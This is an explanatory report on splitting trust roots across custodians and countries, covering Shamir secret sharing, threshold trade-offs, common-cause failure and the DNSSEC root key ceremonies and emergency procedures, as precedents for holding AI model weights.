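# Internationally distributed trust roots and key custodians as precedents for holding AI model weights

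## What it means to split a trust root across countries

A trust root is a key, or set of keys, that others accept as the starting point for checking everything signed beneath it. Software can accept an internet address record as genuine because a chain of signatures links that record to one key at the top. Whoever controls the top key can make false records pass as genuine.

If one person holds such a key, a thief can break into the safe, a rival can offer a bribe, and the government of the country where the holder lives can order them to hand the key over or use it on the state's behalf. The holder may also be unavailable. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted in Security Magazine, observed that people fall ill and go on vacation as well as getting corrupted. Spare copies help when the holder is away but make theft easier, because each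 copy is the complete secret. Designers therefore divide the secret so that no holder can use it alone, and some place the holders in different countries so that no single government can compel enough of them to use it. The key at the root of the domain name system, the directory authorities of the Tor anonymity network and the signing keys of institutional cryptocurrency wallets all follow some version of this idea.

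Frontier AI developers face the problem with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a full copy can run the model. Public evidence of outright theft is thin. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from about the start of October 2026, mentions few known cases. The main concern is states. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls, but these are meant to protect against organized cybercrime and insiders, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities, and a strategy to deter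 states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Another reason to divide the weights is that the developer's own government could seize them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that an international project encrypt its weights, if that proves feasible, and give parts to the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decryption. This is meant to guard against defection by the United States, which would host half the project's computing power.

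### Shamir's secret sharing

The classic method for dividing a secret comes from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each person a single number instead. It splits a secret into n pieces, called shares, so that any t of them can be used to rebuild the secret, but any t − 1 give no information about it. The number t is called the threshold, and the arrangement is usually written "t of n".

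The idea is that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. The person who makes the shares, the dealer, picks a random slope, here 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are three points on the line:

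- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

Each holder receives one point. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, and nobody receives that point.

When the first two holders meet, they can work out the line from their two points. It goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8, so the slope is 3 modulo 11. Going one step back from x = 1 gives f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

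The first holder knows only that f(1) = 10. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, a secret of 7 with a slope of 3, and so on up to a secret of 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share rules none of them out. More computing power would not help a thief who had stolen it. The scheme uses remainders because in ordinary whole-number arithmetic the second share would be 13, and anyone who knew that 13 equals the secret plus twice the slope would know that the secret is odd.

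For a higher threshold the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1, a curve that t points fix and t − 1 points do not. Real keys also need a much larger prime than 11, because the prime has to exceed both the secret and the number of holders. (Shamir suggests cutting a long secret into blocks and sharing each one separately.)

Custodians, the people or organizations that hold shares, may serve for years. During that time, the dealer can issue new shares of the same secret from a new polynomial with the same value at zero. A thief cannot then combine a share from the old set with one from the new set. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a NIST report (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), adds the condition that holders erase their old shares.

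The proof applies only to a secret at rest with honest holders. The dealer knows the whole secret, and any machine that rebuilds it holds a full copy. In Shamir's example, a company's check-signing device assembles a temporary copy of the signature key from three executives' cards, then destroys it. Threshold cryptography lets the key sign or decrypt without being rebuilt. As Brandão and colleagues explain, the holders each compute with their own share and combine only the results.

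A dishonest holder can also cause the wrong secret to be recovered. If the second holder in the example submits 4 instead of 2, the first two shares give a secret of 5. Adding the third share exposes the fraud, because the three possible pairs now give 5, 7 and 2, but it does not show which holder cheated. Verifiable secret sharing, an extension of the basic scheme, lets the other holders detect a false share.

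### What the threshold trades away

Any t holders can use the secret. Any n − t + 1 holders can block it, because when they withhold their shares only t − 1 remain. For five holders the choices are these:

| Threshold | Holders a thief must defeat | Holders whose loss or refusal stops all use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

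The two numbers add up to n + 1, so each time t rises by one, theft takes one more holder and loss takes one fewer. Shamir recommends n = 2t − 1 for a robust scheme, which is the middle row. There, the secret can still be recovered after any two shares are destroyed, and it stays secret if two of the remaining three are exposed.

For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the decryption key among three trustees and required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee lost his part. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's notice, which calls the loss an honest human mistake. The association could not recover the result and had to rerun the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, any two of the three keys would be enough from then on. This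 protects against the loss of one key but allows two trustees to collude. Rerunning the election solved the association's problem, but there may be no such remedy for losing the key to the only encrypted copy of something valuable.

Adding holders does not automatically help either, because each new share is one more thing to steal. Brandão and colleagues warn against equating a higher threshold with higher security. If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of losing a share to a thief in a given year, a key kept whole in one person's safe has a 1 percent chance of being stolen. If the key is instead split among twenty holders so that any two shares can reconstruct it, the chance that at least two shares are stolen rises to about 1.7 percent.

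### Counting countries

Describing an arrangement meant to withstand governments requires two counts of countries as well as a count of holders. The first is the number of countries needed to reach the threshold, which is the fewest whose holders together have t of the n shares. The second is the number needed to block, which is the fewest whose holders can stop all use by withholding n − t + 1 shares.

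In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five shares are enough to use the secret. If two holders are in country A and one each is in B, C and D, then A and any one other country hold three shares between them, so two countries are enough to use the secret. Two are also enough to block its use, because withholding three shares leaves only two. If the five holders were in five different countries, it would take three countries to use the secret and three to block it.

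Raising the threshold to 4 of 5 to fix this would give country A a veto. Reaching the threshold would then require holders in at least three countries, but withholding two shares would be enough to block it, and both of A's holders are under one government. Moving one of A's holders to a fifth country, with the threshold unchanged, would instead raise both the number of countries needed to reach the threshold and the number needed to block it.

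The counts refer to shares, and custodians need not hold equal numbers of them. Shamir describes a company whose president has three shares in a scheme with a threshold of three and can therefore sign alone. A country whose one custodian had three such shares could also sign alone. Both counts also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a government can obtain, or freeze, every share under its authority. This assumption does not apply to a thief who works across borders and needs only t holders, wherever they are.

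### Common-cause failure

These calculations assume that custodians fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one fault, order or attack defeats several custodians at once, changes the results greatly.

In the earlier 3 of 5 example, each holder has a 1 percent chance per year of giving up a share to an attacker. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more holders fail in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. But if a tenth of each holder's risk comes from something all five have in common, such as a flaw in the device that stores the shares, that flaw alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing all five shares. Each holder's total risk is still about 1 percent, but an attacker is roughly a hundred times more likely to get the three shares needed than if the failures were independent.

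Raising the threshold does almost nothing to reduce this risk. At 5 of 5, independent failures would defeat the scheme once in ten billion years, but the shared flaw would still defeat it once in a thousand years. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and nobody has good figures for how often custodians of this kind fail. But however small the shared risk is, it makes up nearly all of the total risk once the threshold is raised past a certain point.

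*Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems because they defeat the redundancy that designers built in. It also describes how nuclear plant operators have argued that a failure was a one-off because the surviving equipment passed a test or the backup had different small parts, when the cause was often in the organization or its maintenance program. Under the NRC's approach, a successful test of the surviving equipment does not reduce the estimated potential for a common-cause failure. Custodians who use devices from different makers but follow one administrator's instructions are similarly exposed to a common cause.

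In the NRC's nuclear plant models, analysts group components that share features such as manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and treat each group as liable to fail together. One can group custodians the same way, by country, employer, device and software. Sharing a country is then one of several reasons custodians might fail together.

A custodian can be a citizen of Brazil who lives in Portugal, works for an American company and keeps the share in a bank vault in Singapore. Police in Singapore can open the vault, and Portugal can detain the custodian. An American order to the employer may be enough if the company controls the device or can dismiss the custodian, and Brazil may have leverage through citizenship or family. How far a court could compel the custodian by each route depends on national law. Designers therefore need to count how many countries it takes to reach the threshold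 separately by nationality, residence, employer and location of the share. In a 3 of 5 scheme with custodians of five nationalities, the count by nationality is three, but if three of the shares are in vaults in one country, that country could reach the threshold alone.

A similar overlap arises in national AI policy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses states that rely on foreign AI and keep open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as a hedge. If the producing state also starts to regulate those models, both of the dependent state's options may fall under the same jurisdiction.

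### Four questions for any divided system

A list of custodians and their nationalities therefore only partly describes how a trust root is split across countries. The answers to four questions complete the description, and the same questions apply to the domain name system, Tor and cryptocurrency wallets.

1. What is divided? It may be the key itself, the credentials that unlock a machine containing the whole key, or a vote among parties who each have a complete key of their own. Shamir's guarantee applies only to the thing the dealer divided. If custodians hold shares of a password to a safe, a thief who can drill the safe has no use for the password.

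2. Where does the secret lie? If a complete copy exists anywhere, even briefly or inside a tamper-resistant device, the country that contains it matters at least as much as the countries of the custodians.

3. Who can act without the holders? Candidates include the operator of the building, the maker of the device, the author of the software and whoever can change the rules on who counts as a holder. A high threshold offers no protection against someone who does not need to meet it.

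4. What does a breach cost? The users of a signing key can switch to a new one once they know that the old one has leaked, though they may already have accepted forgeries. A cryptocurrency payment is hard to reverse, and a thief who has copied a file keeps it after the owner changes every lock. The answer determines how much delay and how much risk of permanent loss a designer should accept in exchange for a higher threshold.

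## How the DNS root key is held and used

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. The original design had no strong way to check answers, so an attacker who can tamper with traffic can send a user to a false address. With an extension called DNSSEC, the manager of each zone, or part of the system, signs the zone's records with a private key, and anyone can verify the signatures with the matching public key.

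An attacker could fake the public key too, so DNSSEC links the keys in a chain. The root zone, which lists the top-level domains, contains a signed fingerprint of .org's key, and the .org zone contains one of example.org's key. No higher zone holds a fingerprint of the root's key, so resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, keep their own copy of the root's public key and accept it without proof. According to the technical standard on publishing that key, RFC Editor's *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, the reason for trusting it comes from outside the protocol. The key's operator tries to supply a reason by having outsiders from many countries take part whenever it uses the private key.

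The root zone has two keys. The root key, or key signing key (KSK), signs only the list of the root zone's keys. The American company Verisign operates the zone signing key, which is on that list and signs everything else. Verisign's Duane Wessels explains the split in CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. Changing the root key means updating every resolver that checks signatures. Verisign can replace the zone signing key every three months without those updates, because the root key signs a list that includes the new key. The root key therefore has to leave its safe only about four times a year.

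The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the key, using ICANN's staff and buildings, as part of a set of functions called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), nobody with a role in controlling the root key may also have a role in controlling the zone signing key.

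### Who holds what

Hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it, hold complete copies of the root key at two facilities in the United States. IANA divides only the credentials that activate an HSM and the key that encrypts the backups.

Seven crypto officers serve each facility, and any three of the seven can activate an HSM there. Another seven recovery key share holders serve both facilities, and any five of them can rebuild the key that encrypts the backups. All 21 are trusted community representatives, volunteers from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from separate organizations and to have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

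The operator's own people fill the other roles. The numbers come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022); the 2024 version lists the same roles.

| Role | Number of people | What each holds or does | Minimum at a signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per facility | Runs the ceremony; holds the guard key to the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Internal witness | At least 2 per facility | Attests that the ceremony followed the procedure | 2 |
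| Safe security controller, equipment safe | 2 per facility | Combination of the safe with the HSMs | 1 |
| Safe security controller, credentials safe | 2 per facility | Combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 |
| System administrator | At least 2 per facility | Codes for programming the access control and intrusion alarms | 1 |
| Crypto officer | 7 per facility | Key to one deposit box | 3 |
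| Recovery key share holder | 7 in total | Smart card with shares of the backup key | 0 |

Auditors attend as external witnesses. They may not take part in controlling either key, and, like the crypto officers, they need an escort throughout the building.

Getting to an HSM and activating it takes at least seven people: an administrator, a witness, a controller for each of the two safes and three officers. IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a colluding group is below one in a million if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. The claim holds for a facility with two people in each of the four staff roles. The chance that at least one of the two people in a role is dishonest is 9.75 percent, and the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38 percent. Multiplying the chances for all four roles and the officers gives roughly one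 in three million.

That figure assumes that people are compromised independently of one another, but four of the seven work for the same operator. If one order to the operator had a 5 percent chance of securing the cooperation of all four, the chance of compromising all seven would rise to about one in 5,000. The protection the officers provide would not change, because none of them takes orders from ICANN.

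### A ceremony in August 2026

IANA held its sixty-second root key ceremony on August 12, 2026, in El Segundo, California. The main purpose was to sign Verisign's zone signing key for the last quarter of the year. Aaron Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, had announced the ceremony on a public mailing list on March 31 and reserved August 13 as a backup. The agenda in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) scheduled the ceremony from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. IANA invites more than three officers each time in case someone's flight is late.

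The administrator and an internal witness must enter the ceremony room together, and neither may remain there alone. The same rule applies to the safe room, a cage that can be entered only from the ceremony room. There, one controller opens the equipment safe and another opens the credentials safe. Each deposit box needs two keys. The administrator turns the guard key, which fits every box, and the officer turns a key that fits only that box. The officer then takes out a smart card in a uniquely numbered, tamper-evident bag.

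According to CircleID, staff start a laptop from a read-only disc, then connect the laptop to the HSM by cable. IANA publishes the operating system image with the other ceremony files so that outsiders can inspect the software. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one after another, each with a PIN.

The HSM is now ready to sign, and it would sign any list of keys it was given, even a forged one. If somebody had swapped Verisign's file for one containing an attacker's key, three honest officers with genuine cards could approve that key. The participants therefore check the file before anyone uses the root key.

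Verisign prepares this file, the key signing request, a month or two in advance. The signing program on the laptop checks that Verisign signed each set of keys in the request with the corresponding private key, which proves that Verisign has that private key. The program then computes a hash of the whole file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and displays it as 32 English words. A Verisign representative shows identification and proof of employment, then reads out the words computed from the file Verisign sent. In an example from 2022, the list began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". The officers and witnesses compare what they hear with the screen. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

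Signing took up little of the August afternoon, judging by the times in the log file names. The HSM log is marked 2:12 p.m., over an hour after the scheduled start. The first signing log is marked 3:01 p.m. and the last 3:17 p.m. The first signing log also came more than an hour and a half after the scheduled start in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), held in El Segundo in February, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), held in Culpeper, Virginia, in April.

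The August ceremony had four signing runs because IANA was replacing the root key, a process called a rollover. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) gives October 2026 as the completion date. One run produced signatures for the next phase, one produced signatures to extend the current phase, and two produced signatures to reverse the change if it caused trouble. Because all four sets were signed in advance, the officers would not have to fly back for a reversal.

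The program saves the signed response to a USB drive, which goes to the operator's security team. IANA usually sends the response to Verisign the next day. Three officers' cards can also switch the HSM off, and IANA prefers to use cards that did not switch it on, which tests those cards too. Before anyone leaves, the participants seal the HSM, the other equipment and the cards in new tamper-evident bags, sign the bags and return everything to the safes. At the August ceremony, IANA also had two retired HSMs destroyed.

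IANA broadcast the ceremony live and later posted footage from three audit cameras, the logs, and the script with the participants' annotations, so viewers can compare the script with what happened. After consulting the internal witness, the administrator decides how to handle anything unplanned, and the operator must treat each exception as an incident.

### The officers' keys and the public PIN

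IANA sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it in the policy. A forgotten PIN therefore cannot delay a ceremony, but the PIN does not protect against a thief who has the cards. Security depends on physical possession of the cards and on the number of people watching.

An officer takes home a metal key to a box in California or Virginia, while the card stays in the box. A thief who steals the key abroad cannot sign anything with it, and a government that seizes it would still need the guard key, the safe combination and a way into the building. An officer can refuse to bring the key, but this gives them limited power because the operator has a procedure for forcing open a box when its key is unavailable.

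At a root key facility, the cards of all seven officers are kept in one safe, so Shamir's guarantee does not cover this arrangement. The requirement for three officers depends on the safe and boxes staying secure and on the people around them being trustworthy.

### How long the signatures last

Each ceremony normally produces enough signatures for a quarter of a year. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, with a signed list of keys for each. Every signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap by 11 days. If the next one is published slightly late, the current one is still valid. Verisign publishes each list in turn without needing the root key again.

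IANA's policy limits each signature to 21 days' validity and forbids any that expires more than 180 days in the future. The last signature for the final quarter of 2022 expired on January 10, 2023, and on the same pattern the August 2026 batch would expire about five months after the ceremony. Anyone who stole such a batch, or forced the officers through one improper ceremony that kept to these limits, would get signatures that stop working within six months. But someone who copied the private key could set any dates and keep signing until resolvers stopped accepting the key. In a disaster, IANA can prepare signatures further ahead if both it and Verisign consent.

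The stock of signatures also gives IANA time to replace the key if it is lost. IANA has to hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. If no HSM or backup works at a ceremony, Verisign can still operate for those 33 days. IANA has committed to creating a replacement key within 48 hours and giving resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. The schedule is tight, and a resolver whose operator missed the change would stop working.

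### Making a new root key

IANA creates a root key in one HSM at one facility. The administrator's team announces the new key's fingerprint to the witnesses and exports the public half. The private half leaves the HSM only in encrypted form, on two smart cards or two backup HSMs for each facility, depending on the equipment's make. Staff load the backup onto the other HSMs on site, and couriers carry copies to the second facility, where officers activate the HSMs at a later ceremony to receive the key.

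Every courier must have an active trusted role with the operator. All the couriers initial each package, and IANA advises them not to travel together. If the operator sends temporary shares of the encrypting key along with the new root key, it must divide the shares among several couriers so that none of them can reassemble that key alone. At the destination, the couriers check the tamper-evident bags together.

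IANA may not put the new key into use until every copy has reached its safe. If anyone loses track of a copy in transit, even briefly, the operator must treat the key as compromised and never use it. The operator must then repeat the ceremony, but no resolver will have relied on the abandoned key. The same rule would be much harder to follow for a key already in service.

After a rollover, IANA retains the old private key for 30 days and then destroys it at each facility's next ceremony. It keeps no archive copy.

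### The recovery shares

The recovery key share holders, who may never be needed, hold shares of the key that encrypts the HSM backups. An HSM generates this key, splits it into seven shares and writes them to smart cards. If every HSM at a site fails, the operator must rebuild the key from any five shares before it can load the encrypted backups into new HSMs. IANA keeps the backups in the facilities' equipment safes, so five share holders acting without the operator could rebuild the key but would have nothing to decrypt, and a thief with only the backups could not decrypt them.

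Unlike the crypto officers, these seven keep pieces of a secret outside the facilities. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests using a deposit box at the holder's local bank. Each holder has a bag with two shares, one from each of two complete sets. Once a year IANA sends the holder a secret phrase and typically asks for a photograph of the share with the phrase beside it, so that an old photograph cannot be reused. The photograph shows that the holder still has the package, but not that the card inside still works.

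A secret split under a 5-of-7 scheme can still be recovered after two shares are lost. IANA says it will start planning a new set when more than one share is missing, which is the last point where recovery is still certain. Issuing the new set requires bringing all seven holders to one place.

Replacing a single holder is much easier. The outgoing and incoming holders meet somewhere convenient with an administrator and an internal witness, who check the number on the bag before the new holder takes it. The share itself stays the same, so if an earlier holder had secretly copied it, the copy would still count toward the five. The main evidence that nobody has copied it is the bag's unbroken seal.

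### The representatives and their countries

IANA selects representatives from people who submit statements of interest. It checks their backgrounds before they start and at least every five years afterward. No contract obliges them to serve. The average crypto officer makes one or two trips a year, and IANA offers to cover representatives' travel.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 people from 17 countries, going by citizenship:

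| Country | Officers, Culpeper | Officers, El Segundo | Recovery shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Czech Republic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sri Lanka | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zimbabwe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Iceland | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mauritius | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Philippines | 0 | 1 | 0 |
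| Tanzania | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **7** | **7** |

At each facility, the seven officers come from seven different countries. Three officers are enough to activate an HSM, so five countries would have to keep their officers away to prevent it. These counts cover only the officers' part of the process, which takes place entirely in the United States.

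Two of the recovery shareholders are American, so the United States and three other countries, with one holder each, could supply the five shares needed for a recovery. Blocking a recovery takes three shares, so the United States and any one other country could do it together. Ordinary signing would still continue as long as the HSMs worked. On one make of HSM, the block might also fail, because IANA's practice statement allows five of seven crypto officers to rebuild that device's version of the encrypting key.

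These are counts by citizenship, since IANA's list does not give the holders' countries of residence or the locations of their deposit boxes.

The recovery shares used to be spread across more countries. In 2010 the seven holders came from Burkina Faso, Britain, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States, so it took holders from five countries to reach the threshold and from three to block it. Those counts stayed the same through several changes of holder until 2024, when an American took over the Canadian's share. The threshold and the number of shares did not change.

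Such turnover is normal in a system that has run for sixteen years. Forty people have filled the 21 positions since 2010, and only four of the original representatives remain, three of them recovery key share holders. All seven officers at Culpeper have started since 2022. IANA's page on the representatives has a rule about affiliation but sets no limit on how many may come from one country. Of the twelve listed backups, five are American and three are Dutch. If one of the Americans replaced any of the five foreign share holders, Americans would hold three of the seven recovery shares and could block a recovery by themselves, and share holders from only three countries could reach the threshold.

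## Where the DNS root key lies and who could use it without the representatives

The trusted community representatives come from 17 countries, but every complete copy of the root key is in the United States, in either Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California. An earthquake in California would leave the Virginia copies intact, but the distance between the sites gives no protection against the US government, which has authority over both.

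### The contract that keeps the key in the United States

PTI operates the root key under ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016). Section 4.2 requires PTI to be a wholly American-owned nonprofit incorporated in California and to "perform the IANA Naming Function in the United States". That function includes managing the root zone and, with it, the root key. PTI must also be able to show that its "primary operations and systems" will stay in the country. Section 5.2 calls for at least two redundant sites there.

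This contract is between ICANN and PTI, both California nonprofits, and the US government is not a party to it. They signed it as the government's oversight was ending. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had announced in 2014 that it would hand over its stewardship of the domain name system, and the contract could take effect only once ICANN's agreement with the department had ended. ICANN and PTI could therefore agree to delete the clause, subject to ICANN's own rules, though this leaves open how the US government would react. According to a presentation by ICANN (2025), when a review team recommends amending the contract, two councils must approve the change by a supermajority. One represents generic domains such as .org, and the other represents country-code domains such as .de.

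ICANN has amended the contract since 2016, but apparently not this clause. ICANN's *First IANA Naming Function Review* led to a proposed amendment in 2021. In the initial report of ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), the reviewers said existing amendments had been hard to find and recommended publishing the contract as amended. They also reviewed the contract section by section and wrote "No findings" for "U.S. Presence".

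### What staff may do in an emergency

The root zone's signatures expire, so IANA needs a way to sign when the normal ceremony is impossible. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out what staff do if they cannot produce signatures in time, if someone has copied the key, or if no HSM works.

If too few crypto officers can reach a ceremony and the current signatures will soon expire, staff tell the officers that a ceremony is necessary and look for a later date. If time allows, the officers can send in their metal keys by courier, in tamper-evident packaging. If there is no time, staff film the event, prepare attestations and drill open the deposit boxes. This gives them the officers' cards, whose PIN is public. They check the hash of Verisign's request as usual and sign with the root key. Once enough officers can travel again, IANA holds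 an extra ceremony to sign a new request and issue new deposit-box keys.

The officers receive notice of all this but have no vote. The operator's security team handles the incident, and the body that approved the procedure advises. The executives of ICANN and PTI must approve a milder measure, signing further ahead when IANA expects a long disruption. The steps for drilling a box include no such requirement.

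The other emergencies have different remedies:

| What has gone wrong | What staff may do | When existing resolvers accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Officers cannot attend, but a facility is open | Drill the boxes and sign with the existing key | At once |
| Neither facility is usable | Generate a temporary key in an HSM elsewhere | After their operators install the new key |
| Every HSM has failed, but a facility, the backups and enough share holders are available | Rebuild the existing key | At once |
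| Every HSM has failed and the share holders are unavailable | Generate a temporary key | After their operators install the new key |
| Someone has copied the key | Destroy the old key if possible and generate a new one | After their operators install the new key |

Staff who drill a box have much more power than staff who generate a temporary key, because every resolver that checks signatures already accepts the existing root key. A temporary key is useless until resolver operators install it, so anyone who wanted to abuse the emergency procedure this way would need thousands of strangers to cooperate. In a planned change, many resolvers can pick up the new key automatically because the old key signs it, but a lost key can't sign its replacement. Even planned changes can cause trouble. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) expects most people not to notice the current rollover, except where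 AI-written code has set up its own DNS configuration.

The recovery key share holders therefore have less of a veto than their threshold suggests. If three of the seven refused to help after every HSM had failed, the old key could be lost permanently, but IANA could still make a new one, and the internet would have to switch to it in an emergency rollover.

### What the representatives can prevent

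IANA's target of a less than one-in-a-million chance of collusion depends on the officers. Assuming the same 5 percent rate of dishonesty among trusted people, the chance of a colluding group among the four staff roles alone would be about one in 11,000, and a single order to the operator could reach all four people. They would still have to get past alarms, cameras and other staff, but the operator runs the alarms and employs the staff.

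The officers could delay a signing by refusing to attend, but they could not block it permanently. Five of the seven at a facility would have to stay away to stop a normal ceremony there, and IANA could then try the other facility. If that failed too, the stock of signatures would give the officers at least a month to explain themselves in public. IANA could eventually treat them as unavailable and proceed without them, since the procedure is the same whether officers cannot attend or refuse to.

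A government in control of the building would need even less cooperation, because the HSMs and the cards are in the same facility and the officers' boxes can be drilled open without their metal keys. Everything needed to activate an HSM is in the United States, so that one country could physically reach the root key on its own. The share holders abroad make no difference while an HSM still works. On one make of HSM, the credentials of five of the seven officers can also be used to rebuild the key that encrypts the backups. If those credentials are in the same boxes, whoever controls the safes could copy the root key into another device and keep signing elsewhere. Whether an American court could lawfully order any of this is a separate question from whether it is physically possible.

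The US government could also halt the ordinary ceremonies through visa policy alone. Thirteen of the fourteen crypto officers are citizens of other countries. If the United States refused entry to all thirteen, Culpeper would have one officer and El Segundo none, and each site needs three. Any who live in the United States or have a second passport might still get there. Refusing them entry would also make the officers unavailable, which is the condition for drilling the boxes.

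Someone who wanted to forge records might not need the root key. Anyone who could use the zone signing key of Verisign, also an American company, could sign a false fingerprint for .org without any representative present. This power would be temporary, because Verisign changes its key every quarter. With the root key, an attacker could approve their own zone signing key and continue for as long as resolvers trusted the root key.

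The officers are good at detecting tampering. A drilled box is hard to hide from the officer whose key no longer fits it, and an officer can compare the number on a bag with the number recorded at the previous ceremony. But ceremonies alternate between the two sites, so about six months can pass before any officer returns to a particular safe. By then an attacker could already have used a forged list of keys.

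### Designs that would have divided the key

In 2007, before the root zone was signed, the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, proposed dividing the authority to sign it among several organizations outside government. In 2008 NTIA circulated a set of possible designs for signing the zone, one of which, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, gave the root key to several operators.

The NTIA diagram shows six root key operators, with room for more. Each would have held a share of the root key, and all of them, or some smaller number, would have had to combine their shares to reconstitute it. A separate root zone maintainer would still have held the zone signing key. Today the representatives control access to a machine that contains the whole root key. No operator in the NTIA design would have had the whole key between signings, so a government that raided one operator would have obtained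 only a share that was useless by itself.

The design does not specify where the operators would be, and six operators in one country would be no harder for that country's government to reach than two buildings are now. The operators would also have to reassemble the key to use it, so whichever country hosted the signing could seize a complete copy at that moment. Threshold signatures would avoid this second problem because share holders compute them jointly without assembling the key.

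The US government adopted neither proposal. In 2010 NTIA, ICANN and Verisign launched the present system, with one operator for each key. The NTIA diagram only describes an option, so it does not show why the government chose differently. Several organizations would have had to build secure facilities, meet four times a year, and agree on what to do if one of them failed to appear and who was to blame if a share leaked. These would have been serious objections when the root had no signatures at all, but it is a guess that they decided the matter.

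ICANN did help build signing facilities abroad, but for country-code domains rather than the root. CircleID reported in 2011 that ICANN and Packet Clearing House, a firm that supports internet exchanges, had opened one in Singapore with a government agency and the National University of Singapore. It was the first of three, with the others in San Jose, California, and in Zurich, where construction was still under way. The facilities sign for domains whose managers choose to use the service, so a break-in would affect only those domains, while a stolen root key threatens every signed domain. The project shows that ICANN was willing to support signing equipment outside the United States within about a year of signing the root.

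### The 2025 requests for a facility abroad

ICANN's bylaws require a team of volunteers to review PTI's work about every five years. When the second team published its initial report for comment in March 2025, two people pressed for HSMs outside the United States.

One was George Michaelson, a trusted community representative at Culpeper, who wrote in a private capacity. Michaelson (2025), in *Public Comment*, asked ICANN for a formal review of alternative locations, with community discussion, and suggested its Geneva or Singapore offices. He had watched the staff at work and had no complaint about them, but it bothered him that nobody had reviewed the choice of two American sites in fifteen years. In his full letter, Michaelson recalls raising the matter when the system began and being told privately that the people responsible had considered an HSM abroad but did not think it expedient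 to start with one. He did not have those messages to hand, so this is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the location was a deliberate choice.

Hawker (2025) went further in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, an email to a list for European network operators. He wanted one of the two facilities moved to Singapore or Switzerland to protect it from "potential political instability" and bias. He identified the US-presence clause as the obstacle and urged readers to tell the review team that ICANN should delete or change it. The move might also conflict with the requirement for two sites within the United States. Adding a third facility abroad would avoid that conflict, and ICANN might argue that a backup site was permissible because the US-presence clause refers to "primary" operations.

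The two proposals would protect against different risks than the NTIA design. The table below is based on the location of the equipment and the assumption that each facility has a complete key and the cards to use it, as both current facilities do.

| Arrangement | Countries needed to reach a whole key | Countries needed to stop all signing |
|---|---|---|
| Two facilities in the United States | 1 | 1 |
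| One in the United States, one in Switzerland | 1, and either would do | 2 |
| Two in the United States, one in Singapore | 1, and either would do | 2 |
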